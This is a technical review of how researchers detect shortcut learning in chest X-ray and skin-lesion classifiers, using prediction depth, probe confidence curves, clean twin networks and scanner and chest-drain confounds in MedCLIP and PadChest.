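The clearest example of a shortcut affecting the distribution of prediction depths is one that Murali and colleagues planted. They added a white patch to images of ten Japanese characters, at a different position for each character, and trained VGG16 on them. Mean prediction depth was 1.06, compared with 5.25 for a network trained on the unmarked images. When tested on unmarked images, the network trained with patches was right about 8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the network trained without them was right about 98% of the time.

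They then trained DenseNet-121 on each of two chest X-ray collections assembled from different sources. In one, the Covid-19 images came from public GitHub repositories and the negative images from NIH-CXR14. In the other, about 90% of the pneumonia images came from CheXpert and about 90% of the healthy ones from MIMIC-CXR. Anything that distinguishes the sources therefore also predicts the disease. In both networks, a very large share of the images had prediction depths between 1 and 4. Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that most influence an output, highlighted areas outside the lungs at layer 4.

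The chest drains in NIH-CXR14 are a harder test, because they occur naturally in the data and all the images come from one collection. The distribution of prediction depths was less lopsided, with peaks at layers 4 and 40 and another at layer 88. Grad-CAM maps for the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.74 for those without, using the same healthy patients for comparison. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found almost the same gap in another network.

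Murali and colleagues also compared two versions of the collection with the same healthy patients. Mean prediction depth was 53.43 when every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and 75.33 when none did. Average loss was 0.12 with drains and 0.23 without, so the images with drains gave the network more usable information about the label. Murali and colleagues prove more generally that, under some assumptions, a lower mean depth implies more V-information, where V is a family of convolutional networks.

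The 22-layer difference is large, but drains may not account for all of it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that labels were more accurate for cases with drains, and Baldock and colleagues found that predictions for mislabelled training images settle in later layers. Label errors among the patients without drains could therefore have raised the figure for that group. A fairer comparison would use the same X-rays with the drains edited out.

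The peaks also appeared early in training. On NIH-CXR14, the peaks at layers 4 and 40 were present after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and stayed at nearly the same height. Many other images had no valid depth at first because their neighbours were split almost evenly between the classes, and these images gradually collected at layer 88. In the other datasets, the early peak was visible by the second epoch. A developer who tracked only accuracy or AUROC would have missed this warning.

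### Comparison with a clean network

Murali and colleagues judged the peaks in NIH-CXR14 suspicious because pneumothorax is difficult even for radiologists. This is a weak standard, since a task that is hard for people can be easy for a network. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, set out to identify the layers in which a shortcut appears, using prediction depth and a measure of the difference between distributions. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, describe the study's design. The shortcuts were artificial marks, including red squares and semi-opaque curved lines, and the images included X-rays from CheXpert. One network learned from images with the shortcut and another from clean images, and both classified a balanced test set. The analysis included Welch's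 t-test, which compares two averages without assuming the groups have equal spread.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For prediction depths, let P(l) be the share of images that settle at layer l in the network under suspicion, and Q(l) the share in the clean one. Then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(l) log₂ [P(l) / Q(l)],

where the sum runs over the layers. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In an invented case with the layers in three groups, it works out as follows:

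| Layers | Clean network, Q | Suspect network, P | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × log₂ 5 = 1.16 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 × log₂ 0.67 = −0.12 |
| Late | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 × log₂ 0.5 = −0.30 |
| Total | | | 0.74 |

The total measures how much the distributions differ, and the separate terms show where. Here the large positive term comes from the early layers, where the suspect network settles five times as many images. Exchanging P and Q changes the total to 0.54, and the largest term then comes from the late layers, where the suspect network settles fewer images.

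KL divergence is infinite if some images settle at a layer where none settle in the clean network, so in practice one adds a small amount to every share. It also ignores the order of the layers, so swapping "early" and "late" in the table would leave the total at 0.74. Comparing average depths accounts for order but can miss a change that leaves the average the same, such as a shift from the middle towards both ends.

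Boland and colleagues report that their method isolated the relevant layers for several shortcuts, architectures and datasets. They also found a correlation between a shortcut's visual complexity, the depth at which its features appeared and how much the network relied on it. Murali and colleagues' argument implies that simple marks should settle the prediction early and that the network should rely on them most. A red square on a grey X-ray is very simple, whereas a faint curved line resembles the edges of ribs and tubes and should take more layers to detect.

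### The learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights during training. Boland and colleagues describe its relationship to shortcut learning as nuanced, so one setting may not prevent shortcuts everywhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) later argued that high rates make networks more robust. It focuses on training data in which the core feature always predicts the label and the cue sometimes fails, so a network that relies on the cue makes mistakes it can learn from. In Murali and colleagues' paired pictures, the cue never failed during training, so no such mistakes occurred.

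Training settings can also change prediction depth when there is no shortcut. Baldock and colleagues trained one network on part of CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with a very small learning rate, a different optimiser and a loss that did not reward confident predictions. In the second network, images of the same class clustered only in the last layers. Because all three settings changed at once, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the learning rate, but it does mean that a difference in depth is evidence of a shortcut only if both networks were otherwise trained the same way. Training several clean networks from different random starts would show how much depth varies by chance.

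### When the depth misleads

Many predictions settle early without a shortcut. Among the CIFAR-10 birds, small garden birds were the easiest for ResNet-18 to classify because they are typical of their class. A large pneumothorax may also settle earlier than a small one. Without a reference for comparison, an early peak could consist of clear cases of disease, patients with chest drains, or both.

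One way to separate them is to compare an image's prediction depth when the network has trained on it with its depth when the image is new. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the images, so every image was in the training set for some networks and new to others. Easy images had a low depth in both cases. For some other images, the prediction settled early when the image was new but late when the network had trained on it with its correct label, and the early prediction was nearly always wrong. Birds flying against a blue background were in this group because they look like aeroplanes. If a network relied on drains, an image of a healthy patient with a drain should show the same pattern. The pattern does not prove that the network uses a shortcut, because images with wrong labels also produce it.

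A network that uses a shortcut can also settle its answer in a late layer. According to Murali and colleagues, a cue only has to be easier than the core feature to become a shortcut, so when the core feature is very hard, the cue can be fairly hard too. In their ranking, the mean prediction depth was 5.9 for SVHN and 6.8 for CIFAR-10. A network classifying CIFAR-10 photographs with SVHN house numbers as a cue should therefore rely on the numbers, but its mean depth would fall by less than one layer. Many medical tasks have very hard core features, so a cue such as a subtle difference in image processing might produce no early peak.

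A late answer also does not imply careful use of the core feature. Baldock and colleagues selected 100 images whose answers settled late when the network had not trained on them but early when it had. The full network classified 25% of them correctly, while the nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 classified 98% correctly, so the later layers had replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Nobody could get the same improvement on new patients, because choosing the images required their true labels.

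Even if we correctly identify the cue in the early layers, the network's final answer may not depend on it. Suppose a patient has both a drain and an obvious collapsed lung. The neighbours at layer 2 may all be patients with drains, which settles the answer at that layer. Later layers may then add enough information about the lung to support the same answer without the drain. In that case, removing the drain would raise the prediction depth but leave the diagnosis unchanged. Prediction depth can therefore only narrow the search to a group of images and a range of layers.

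The clean network is the hardest requirement to meet outside the laboratory. A researcher who plants a red square in images already has the unmarked originals. If most of a hospital's pneumothorax images contain drains, someone has to notice this before the hospital can find or make a collection in which drains and disease are unrelated.

Boland and colleagues (2025) later kept the layer-by-layer comparison between a network trained with a shortcut and one trained without it, but replaced nearest neighbours with trained linear probes and measured the probes' confidence at each layer. They also kept the idea that different kinds of shortcut appear at different depths. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy (2025) found that a shortcut's damage was spread throughout the network, and disputes that a shortcut has one location.

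## Confidence curves in networks trained on planted shortcuts

A network that relies on an easy cue should be more confident than one that has to detect the disease, and its confidence should rise at an earlier layer. In a 2025 study, Boland and colleagues tested this by planting cues in chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, training networks on the altered images and fitting task probes at many depths. Prediction depth depends only on which answer each layer supports, while a probe's confidence also shows how strongly the layer supports it.

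### The confidence measure

For each image x, the probe at a given layer outputs a number f(x) between 0 and 1, where 1 means disease and 0 means no disease. Boland and colleagues define the confidence of a batch of images X as the total distance of these outputs from 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty:

C(X) = Σ |f(x) − 0.5|

Here is an invented batch of three X-rays:

| Image | Probe output f(x) | Distance from 0.5 |
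|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Healthy lung | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | 0.75 |
| Mean | | 0.25 |

The sum grows with the number of images, so comparing batches of different sizes requires the mean. The mean ranges from 0 to 0.5, and a confidence curve plots it for each layer.

Mean confidence includes the probe's wrong outputs as well as its right ones. The probe misses the second patient's collapsed lung, but that output still contributes 0.30. Expected accuracy can be calculated from mean confidence only if the probe is calibrated. A calibrated probe is right 90% of the time when it outputs 0.9, and also when it outputs 0.1, which means a 90% probability of a healthy lung. Its expected accuracy is therefore 0.5 plus its mean confidence, or 75% in this example. An overconfident probe is right less often than that. Boland and colleagues use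 "overconfident" more loosely, for a network whose probes are more confident than those of a similar network trained on clean images.

### Twin networks

The main experiment used X-rays from CheXpert, half with pneumothorax and half with no finding, and its training set had 2,914 images. Boland and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on the original images and a second on a version in which a planted cue predicted pneumothorax perfectly. Because the two networks had the same architecture and settings and nearly the same data, a large difference between their confidence curves should come from the cue.

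They repeated the comparison with three cues. One was diffuse random noise, between 0 and 0.15 at every pixel, which imitated the traces that scanners and scanning protocols leave. The other two were localised cues, small squares that stood in for hospital tags and treatment devices. One square was always in the same place, and the other moved from image to image.

In the validation and test images, the cue was equally common in both classes, so following it would not help a network classify them. Training stopped after 15 epochs without an improvement in validation loss. The researchers then fitted linear probes with average pooling. They ran everything five times, with different splits of the training data but the same test images.

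### Where confidence rose

All three cues made the network more confident than its clean twin, but at different depths. The difference was extreme in the earliest layers with noise, but became large only in the later layers with either square. Boland and colleagues attribute this to how much processing each cue requires. A network can pick up the low-level features of noise almost at once, but needs more processing to distinguish a square from the rest of the image. They had already linked a shortcut's visual complexity to the depth at which it appears in their 2024 study of prediction depth.

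The averaging step in the probes could also explain part of the pattern. The first blocks of a standard ResNet-18 reduce the 224 by 224 pixel images to a grid of 56 by 56 positions. If the square is 16 pixels wide, it covers 16 of those 3,136 positions and supplies about 0.5% of the average that the probe receives. The last blocks have a grid of only 7 by 7, where a single position supplies 2% of the average and responds to a much larger part of the image. Noise affects every position at every depth. If the researchers simply added the noise values to the pixels, the noise also made the images brighter, which is easy to detect from an average.

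A linear probe without pooling could probably detect the fixed square in the raw pixels, because it would only have to weight the pixels at that position. The late rise may therefore mark the depth at which a probe that averages over positions can detect the square, and the network may encode it much earlier. Fitting probes without pooling to the same networks would help settle this.

The pattern also appeared in networks trained on skin lesions and in DenseNet-121, a larger network, though the difference was noticeably weaker there. Boland and colleagues suggest that the validation images kept DenseNet-121 from relying more on the cue, because training stopped when following the cue no longer improved results on those images. When they planted the same link between cue and disease in the validation images, the difference became much more pronounced. This setup is closer to practice, because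 a hospital's validation images usually come from the same source as its training images.

DenseNet-121 may have relied on the cues even when its confidence curves showed only mild signs of it. On X-rays where the cue was equally common in both classes, its AUROC was 0.50 for noise, 0.52 for the fixed square and 0.53 for the moving one, about the same as ResNet-18's. A network that follows the cue would score close to 0.5 on such images, but so would one whose training ended before it had learned much.

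### How far the networks relied on the cues

High confidence at an intermediate layer does not show that the final answer depends on the cue. To measure this dependence, Boland and colleagues used the true positive rate, the share of diseased images that the network labels as diseased at a cut-off of 0.5. They compared the rate for diseased images that followed the planted correlation, and so contained the cue, with the rate for those that broke it. The gap between the two rates is 0 if the cue makes no difference and 1 if the network detects every case with the cue and none without it. In the earlier invented example, network A has a gap of 0 and network B a gap of 1.

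| Correlation of cue and disease in training | Gap, noise | Gap, fixed square | Gap, moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| 95% | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 |
| 85% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.423 |
| 75% | 0.445 | 0.387 | 0.201 |
| No cue (clean network) | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |

When the correlation was perfect, the networks relied almost entirely on the cues. The network trained with noise missed every pneumothorax in images without noise, while the matching network trained without noise detected 81% of them.

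The gap shrinks as the correlation weakens, because the network is then trained on some images where the cue gives the wrong answer. Most of the change comes from patients without the cue. At 75%, the networks detected 43% of these cases after training with noise, 52% with the fixed square and 71% with the moving one. They still detected about 90% of the cases that had the cue. Results varied considerably between the five runs (the standard deviation for noise at 75% was 0.155), so small differences between cues mean little. The overall decline is much larger than this variation.

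Even a large gap can lower the AUROC only slightly. The network trained with noise at 75% correlation had an AUROC of 0.681 on the balanced test images, compared with 0.709 for the clean network. A developer might accept that difference without knowing that the noise-trained network missed more than half of the collapsed lungs in noise-free images.

Two networks with nearly the same gap can differ in what they have learned about the disease. After training with a perfect correlation, the network with the moving square detected only 0.4% of pneumothoraces without a square. But its AUROC on test images without squares was 0.704, not far below the clean network's 0.754. Nearly all its scores for diseased patients were below the cut-off, but they tended to be higher than those for healthy patients. The network trained with noise had an AUROC of 0.491 on clean images, no better than guessing.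 Kina and Petersen's rescaling experiment likewise recovered a signal of the disease from a network that had seemed to follow only the drain.

The clean network is needed to interpret the gaps as well as the curves. On skin lesions, it detected 86% of malignant cases in ordinary images but only 45% in noisy ones, a gap of 0.409. It had never learned to use noise as a cue, so the noise had probably obscured the texture it relied on. The network trained with noise at 75% correlation had a smaller gap of 0.253 in the opposite direction, detecting 92% of malignant lesions with noise and 67% without. The published gaps are absolute values, so they do not distinguish a cue that the network uses for diagnosis from a disturbance that makes the image harder to classify.

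### Guiding the intermediate layers

Boland and colleagues used the probes to build a method for preventing shortcuts, based on knowledge distillation, a technique in which one network (the student) learns to match the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher learned from 20% of the training data, free of the planted cue. The student learned from the remaining images, which contained it. Both had probes at their intermediate layers, and the student minimised

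L = L_CE + Σ D(pᵢ‖qᵢ).

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on the training labels, pᵢ and qᵢ are the predictions of the student's and teacher's probes at layer i, and D is the KL divergence between two predictions for the same image. The sum also covers the networks' final outputs. After each epoch, the researchers froze the student and refitted its probes.

If noise can be decoded from one of the student's early layers, the probe on that layer can use it to make confident predictions. The teacher's training data never paired the noise with the disease, so its probe should be less confident, and the divergence between the two probes' predictions penalises the student. The following results are for X-rays in which the noise correlates perfectly with the disease. The AUROC figures are for MIMIC-CXR, whose images come from a different institution.

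| Measure and training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, ordinary training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Gap, with teacher | 0.377 | 0.079 | 0.035 |
| AUROC elsewhere, ordinary training | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.688 |
| AUROC elsewhere, with teacher | 0.733 | 0.759 | 0.763 |

On the MIMIC-CXR images, the students did about as well as the clean network, which was trained without the cues and had an AUROC of 0.737. Noise remained a problem on images that contained it. The student detected 94% of pneumothoraces in images with noise and 57% in images without it.

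When the student matched only the teacher's final outputs, the gaps were 0.831, 0.662 and 0.424, so the intermediate layers account for much of the benefit. Another variant had no teacher and pushed the student's intermediate probes towards 0.5. Its gaps were 0.351 for noise, 0.109 for the fixed square and 0.140 for the moving one, but its AUROC was lower than with a teacher. Lowering confidence inside the network also lowered its reliance on the cue, which is evidence for the confidence measure.

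The teacher's data must be nearly free of simple cues. The student became noticeably worse when just 5% of the teacher's diseased images contained noise or a fixed square, whereas a moving square in 15% of them did little harm. Boland and colleagues relate this to Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks prefer cues that are easy to extract.

### Confidence curves as a detector

Boland and colleagues suggest that the curves could help monitor networks for reliance on easy cues. In their experiments, however, they can judge a curve too high only by comparing it with the clean twin's, and an auditor rarely has a clean twin. Prediction depth has the same limitation. A network trained on a small clean subset is an imperfect substitute for the twin, because the amount of training data may itself affect confidence.

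Comparing confidence with accuracy partly avoids this problem. On test images where the cue is equally common in both classes, a network that follows only the cue is right half the time, so a calibrated probe would have confidence near 0. If a layer's mean confidence is 0.4 but its probe is right on only 55% of such images, the probe is overconfident. This check needs no second network, but it needs images labelled for both the disease and the cue.

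The study also sets no threshold for raising an alarm. The bands on its curves show the standard deviation over five runs, which indicates how much one design varies under different splits of the data. To choose a threshold, a researcher would need curves from many clean networks to estimate the rate of false alarms, and from many networks with known shortcuts to estimate the rate of missed shortcuts.

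The published curves also show only the easiest case, in which the cue predicted the label perfectly in training. There are no curves for the less reliable cues (95%, 85% and 75%), although gaps were measured for them. At 75%, the network with the moving square still detected about 20 percentage points fewer cases when the square was absent, enough to harm patients, but it is unknown whether its curve would look unusual. Boland and colleagues also tested their repair on synthetic brain scans, in which a subtle deformation followed the disease label at a rate of 65%, but they published no confidence curves for those scans.

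Low confidence does not rule out a shortcut. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models that learn by matching images to text. Two of them, MedCLIP and CheXzero, detected pneumothorax better in X-rays with drains than in those without, although their predicted probabilities all lay around 0.5. A model can rank patients by a cue while keeping every score near 0.5, so a search for high confidence would have missed both models. These scores were final outputs rather than probe readings, and the better performance on images with drains suggests reliance on drains but does not prove it.

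The depth at which confidence rises also does not show how severe the shortcut is. Noise raised confidence in much earlier layers than the fixed square did, yet the networks relied on the two about equally at every correlation of 85% or higher. The rise does not show where the damage occurs either, since Tsoy attributes different parts of the damage to shallow and deep layers.

The curves also depend on how the researcher trains the probes, and Boland and colleagues do not specify which images they used. If they trained the second network's probes on that network's own training images, the noise predicted the disease perfectly in the probes' training data too. A probe could then become confident by detecting the noise in an early layer, even if the network's later layers did not use it. Training probes on the clean twin with the same noisy images would show how much of the early rise comes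 from the probes alone.

The length of probe training and the learning rate matter as well. Suppose a layer has one feature, which is 1 for every diseased image and −1 for every healthy one, and the probe multiplies it by a weight w before converting it to a probability. Any positive weight classifies every image correctly, but confidence varies widely:

| Weight w | Output for a diseased image | Accuracy | Confidence |
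|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 100% | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 100% | 0.231 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 100% | 0.493 |

On such data, a larger weight always lowers the cross-entropy, so confidence keeps rising until training stops or a penalty on large weights limits it. Boland and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for their probes, while Pedersen and colleagues, who applied the curves to real cues without a clean twin, used 0.00001. The height of a curve in one study therefore cannot serve as a standard for the other.

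Class balance also affects the curves. When half the images show the disease, a probe whose layer contains no useful information does best by always outputting 0.5, which gives a confidence of 0. When only 10% of the images show the disease, the best uninformed output is 0.1, which gives a confidence of 0.4 even with no shortcut and no information about the disease. Most hospital collections are unbalanced, and Pedersen and colleagues caution that the number of positive cases can severely affect the curves.

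## Drains and scanners in MedCLIP: a test on real X-rays

In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues used confidence curves to look for cues that nobody had planted. They studied MedCLIP, a model that learned to match chest X-rays with medical text, and asked whether chest drains or differences between scanners affected its readings. They compared groups of images, such as X-rays with and without a drain, because they had no clean twin for comparison.

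MedCLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into an embedding. The image encoder in this study was a ResNet-50. Pedersen and colleagues froze it, attached 17 linear probes at different depths and trained the probes on three tasks: detecting pneumothorax in NIH-CXR14, detecting pneumothorax in PadChest, and detecting cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in PadChest. PadChest is a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 X-rays from a single hospital.

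| Collection and disease | AUROC of the final probe | Confidence curves |
|---|---|---|
| NIH-CXR14, pneumothorax | 0.839 | Images with and without drains part from block 13 |
| PadChest, pneumothorax | 0.875 | Confidence jumps at block 3 |
| PadChest, cardiomegaly | 0.905 | No shortcut pattern |

The AUROCs are high, but the probes were poorly calibrated. Pedersen and colleagues consider the late split in NIH-CXR14 consistent with a localised cue such as a drain, and the early jump in PadChest consistent with a diffuse one such as scanner noise. Boland and colleagues had found the same order with planted cues, detecting noise early and squares late. However, the averaging step in the probes may explain why both studies detected small objects late, which weakens their agreement as evidence for this interpretation.

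### What a frozen encoder leaves open

The probes may have learned the cue from their own training data. Boland and colleagues' study did not rule this out either. If so, the encoder only had to represent the drain in a form the probes could read.

Suppose MedCLIP's image encoder outputs one feature for the lung and one for the drain, but MedCLIP uses only the lung feature when it compares an image with the word "pneumothorax". A new probe trained on NIH-CXR14 would still put weight on the drain feature. The probe's confidence would therefore differ between images with and without drains, even though MedCLIP ignores drains.

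The two PadChest tasks show how much the results depend on the probes. Both tasks used the same encoder and images from the same hospital and scanners, so any trace of the scanner that the encoder passes on at block 3 is also available to the cardiomegaly probes. Only the pneumothorax curves jumped there, so the difference must come from the labels and how the probes learned them.

Two controls would show what MedCLIP's training contributed. One is to fit the same probes to a ResNet-50 with random weights. If confidence also jumped at block 3 in that network, the jump would not depend on anything MedCLIP had learned. The other is to train the probes on images in which drains are equally common among patients with and without pneumothorax. A probe would then gain little from detecting drains, so any remaining difference between the curves would need another explanation.

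The result still matters in practice because developers often adapt a large pretrained encoder by freezing it and training a new final layer on a hospital's own labels. The last probe in this study is trained the same way. If it relies on drains, so does the finished classifier, regardless of where the reliance arose. The intermediate probes have no counterpart in the classifier because they play no part in its diagnoses.

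### MedCLIP without new probes

An earlier study from 2025, *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, avoids the problem of newly trained probes by testing MedCLIP and five similar models zero-shot, meaning without further training. For each image, the researchers measured how similar its embedding was to the embeddings of two phrases, one naming the disease and the other "Chest No Findings". A softmax over the two similarities gave the probability of disease.

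On MIMIC-CXR, MedCLIP reached an AUROC of 0.88 for pneumothorax, the same as MedImageInsight. CXR-CLIP had the lowest, at 0.45. The researchers then compared two groups of test images from NIH-CXR14. In the first group, every patient with pneumothorax had a drain, and in the second, none did.

They measured the gap with an adjusted form of AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall for the true positive rate. An uninformed model's AUPRC equals the prevalence of the disease, so raw values from groups with different prevalence are hard to compare. The adjusted value is

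1 − log(AUPRC) / log(prevalence),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If a tenth of the images show the disease and the AUPRC is 0.5, the adjusted value is 0.70.

Five of the six models did better on X-rays with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on this scale. The exception was CXR-CLIP, which had detected pneumothorax no better than chance on MIMIC-CXR, so it may have had no useful signal to lose.

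The researchers did not train a new classifier for pneumothorax, so a new probe cannot explain the gap. The models' original training could have taught them to associate drains with the word "pneumothorax". Or the cases with drains may have been easier or more accurately labelled, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspected of their own test set. The zero-shot study cannot separate these explanations, because it compared different patients and did not edit drains out of images.

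*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a more direct case. A model that writes out its reasoning wrongly reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for its evidence, named a chest drain. This is one anecdote about a different model, and a written explanation may not match the computation behind the answer. But because the error was a false alarm, it can't be explained by some cases of the disease being easier to detect or better labelled.

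The softmax may explain why MedCLIP's zero-shot probabilities were all close to 0.5. If the similarities are cosine similarities, they range from −1 to 1, and two phrases about chests will usually have similar values. With similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, the softmax gives a probability of only 0.55. Multiplying both similarities by 10 would raise it to 0.88 without changing how the patients rank. MedCLIP's confidence thus depends heavily on the softmax step, which new linear probes replace.

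### Who has a drain

Both comparisons depend on knowing which X-rays show a drain. Many of the available labels come from *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023). Two team members with no medical background studied guides to chest X-rays, then independently labelled 3,709 pneumothorax images from NIH-CXR14. The team kept the 3,543 images both were certain about. A network trained on these labels detected drains with an AUROC of 0.92 on other images the two had labelled, and 0.93 and 0.90 on two sets labelled by a radiologist.

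All of these images came from patients labelled as having pneumothorax. The zero-shot study also needed drain labels for other patients, so its researchers trained a similar detector and applied it to those patients' X-rays. The published accuracy does not cover patients without pneumothorax. They may have feeding tubes, breathing tubes or wires, and a detector trained only on pneumothorax images may mistake these for drains more often.

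The manual labels also contain errors. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, they found drains in three that were labelled as having none. If the five were a random sample, the true error rate could be almost anywhere between 15% and 95%. If the researchers chose them because the probe behaved oddly on them, we can infer even less about the rate. But three errors in five are enough to doubt that the "no drain" labels are reliable.

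Such errors tend to hide a shortcut. The AUROC of a mixed group of diseased patients, measured against the same healthy patients, is the weighted average of the AUROCs of its parts. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without in a different network. If 30% of a supposedly drain-free group with those scores actually had drains, its AUROC would come out at

0.7 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.82,

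and the apparent gap would shrink from 0.17 to 0.12. The same mixing would bring the two confidence curves closer together. Corrected labels might therefore make the split larger, or move it to an earlier block where the difference is currently too small to notice.

### Confidence when the disease is rare

Only about 0.4% of the PadChest images show a pneumothorax. An uninformed probe, which gives every patient this base rate, then has a confidence of

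|0.004 − 0.5| = 0.496,

almost the maximum, without any use of the scanner or the lungs.

Rarity can also produce a jump between layers. A probe whose weights start near zero outputs about 0.5 at first, so its confidence starts near 0. To output 0.004, it has to lower its score to about −5.5. Pedersen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001. With an optimiser such as Adam, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, a probe on 256 features with an average value of 0.5 would need about 4,300 steps to reach that score, while a probe on 2,048 such features would need about 540. Differences in feature size between blocks have the same effect. If training stops before all the probes have reached the base rate, the curve will rise wherever the features let a probe learn faster.

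A real cue can reduce confidence. Suppose a probe gives most patients a risk of 0.004 but raises it to 0.30 when it detects a drain. The cue makes the probe's output 75 times higher, but its confidence falls from 0.496 to 0.20. In balanced data, by contrast, evidence in either direction raises confidence.

Developers can remove the effect of rarity by weighting the loss. At a prevalence of 0.4%, there are 249 negative images for every positive one. If each positive image counts 249 times as much as a negative one, an uninformed probe minimizes its loss by outputting 0.5, and its confidence is 0. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen et al., 2026) used this kind of weighting to train networks to detect pneumothorax in PadChest.

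However, weighting the loss damages calibration. It multiplies the odds of disease by 249, so a well-fitted probe will output 0.72 for a patient whose true risk is 1%. A shortcut would therefore not be needed to explain the pneumothorax probe's poor calibration if the loss was weighted, or the high confidence if it was unweighted. Readers need the training code to interpret the curves and calibration plots, and the simplest way to interpret the curves is to subtract the confidence of a probe that receives no image.

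The rarity of pneumothorax is a poor explanation for a gap between scanners, though. In the training data of Sourget and colleagues, 0.63% of images from Philips scanners showed a pneumothorax, compared with 0.08% of those from Imaging Dynamics scanners. A probe that used only the scanner type and predicted each group's base rate would have a confidence of 0.494 on the Philips images and 0.499 on the Imaging Dynamics images. That difference is too small to produce a clear separation between the two curves.

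### Pairs from different scanners

The AUROCs provide a check on the scanner shortcut that does not involve confidence. On PadChest, the pneumothorax probe scored 0.875 on all images together but only 0.801 and 0.852 on the images from each scanner separately. The pooled score can exceed both separate scores because AUROC is calculated over pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without, and the separate scores leave out every pair whose images came from different scanners.

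The pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₁₂A₁₂.

A₁ and A₂ are the AUROCs within each scanner, and A₁₂ is the share of mixed pairs that the probe ranks correctly. Each w is the share of all pairs that are of that type. Pedersen and colleagues do not report A₁₂, but solving the equation with their published counts gives about 0.94. So the probe ranks a diseased patient above a healthy one about 94% of the time when their images came from different scanners, and much less often when they came from the same scanner.

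A scanner shortcut would have this effect. If most pneumothorax cases come from one scanner, a probe can raise the score of every image from that scanner. This puts most mixed pairs in the right order but doesn't change the order of images from the same scanner.

Sourget and colleagues found a larger gap in the same collection. They trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights, five for each training set, and tested all of them on the same patients. The test set had 74 pneumothorax cases among 10,684 Philips images and 3 among 10,931 Imaging Dynamics images. With these counts, 51% of all pairs are mixed. The last column below applies the equation to their results and is not part of their paper.

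| Training images | Positive training cases | All test images | Philips only | Imaging Dynamics only | Mixed pairs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 306 | 0.796 | 0.636 | 0.525 | 0.96 |
| Men | 196 | 0.813 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 0.95 |
| Women | 110 | 0.762 | 0.581 | 0.484 | 0.94 |
| Philips | 270 | 0.652 | 0.607 | 0.666 | 0.69 |
| Imaging Dynamics | 36 | 0.546 | 0.516 | 0.569 | 0.57 |

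The AUROC for Imaging Dynamics is very unreliable because it comes from only three positive cases. It hardly affects the calculation, though, since pairs within Imaging Dynamics make up only 2% of the total. For the networks trained on all images, the share of correctly ranked mixed pairs would be between 0.94 and 0.98 whatever that AUROC was.

A classifier that used only the scanner, scoring every Philips image 1 and every other image 0, would have an AUROC of 0.73 on this test set. It would rank 49% of positive-negative pairs correctly and tie on another 49%. The networks trained on all images reached 0.796.

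Sourget and colleagues had noticed the shortcut in another way, with data maps. A data map takes the probability that a network gives to the correct answer for each image after every epoch, and plots the average against the spread. For the networks trained on all images, the three pneumothorax cases from Imaging Dynamics stood out with a low average. The networks trained only on Philips images gave these cases higher probabilities, although their training images included none from Imaging Dynamics. The same separation appeared among the far more numerous healthy patients.

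### Sicker patients or a different machine

The mixed pairs might also be easy because the two scanners served different patients. If one scanner stood near the emergency department and the other handled routine appointments, most pneumothorax cases would come from the first, and the healthy patients from the second would have clear lungs and no tubes. A probe could then rank the mixed pairs correctly by how ill the patients looked, without detecting the scanner.

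Records from the same region make this plausible. *PadChest* (2019) includes X-rays of both standing and lying patients. When patients are too ill to stand for the standard view from behind, staff usually X-ray them from the front, often lying down. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) reports that in a related collection from the Valencia region, signs of Covid-19 were rarest in the standing view from behind and most common in views from the front. The type of image can therefore indicate how sick the patient is, and hospitals may use some machines more for one type than for another.

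Sourget and colleagues' results suggest that patient mix is not the whole explanation. The test patients were the same in every row of the table, yet the share of correctly ranked mixed pairs dropped from about 0.95 to 0.69 when the training images came only from Philips scanners. A shortage of positive cases does not explain the drop, because the networks trained on women had fewer than half as many positive cases as those trained on Philips images and still ranked 94% of the mixed pairs correctly, despite being slightly worse at ranking patients within Philips. Their training images came from both scanners, so they could learn that one scanner was associated with the disease.

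A network that has learned from one scanner may give unpredictable scores to images from another, which would make comparisons within the mixed pairs unreliable even if the patients differed greatly. Patient mix could then contribute more than we would infer from the 0.69. The results also come from networks trained from scratch, so they may not apply to MedCLIP, whose encoder learned from other X-rays before a probe was fitted to it.

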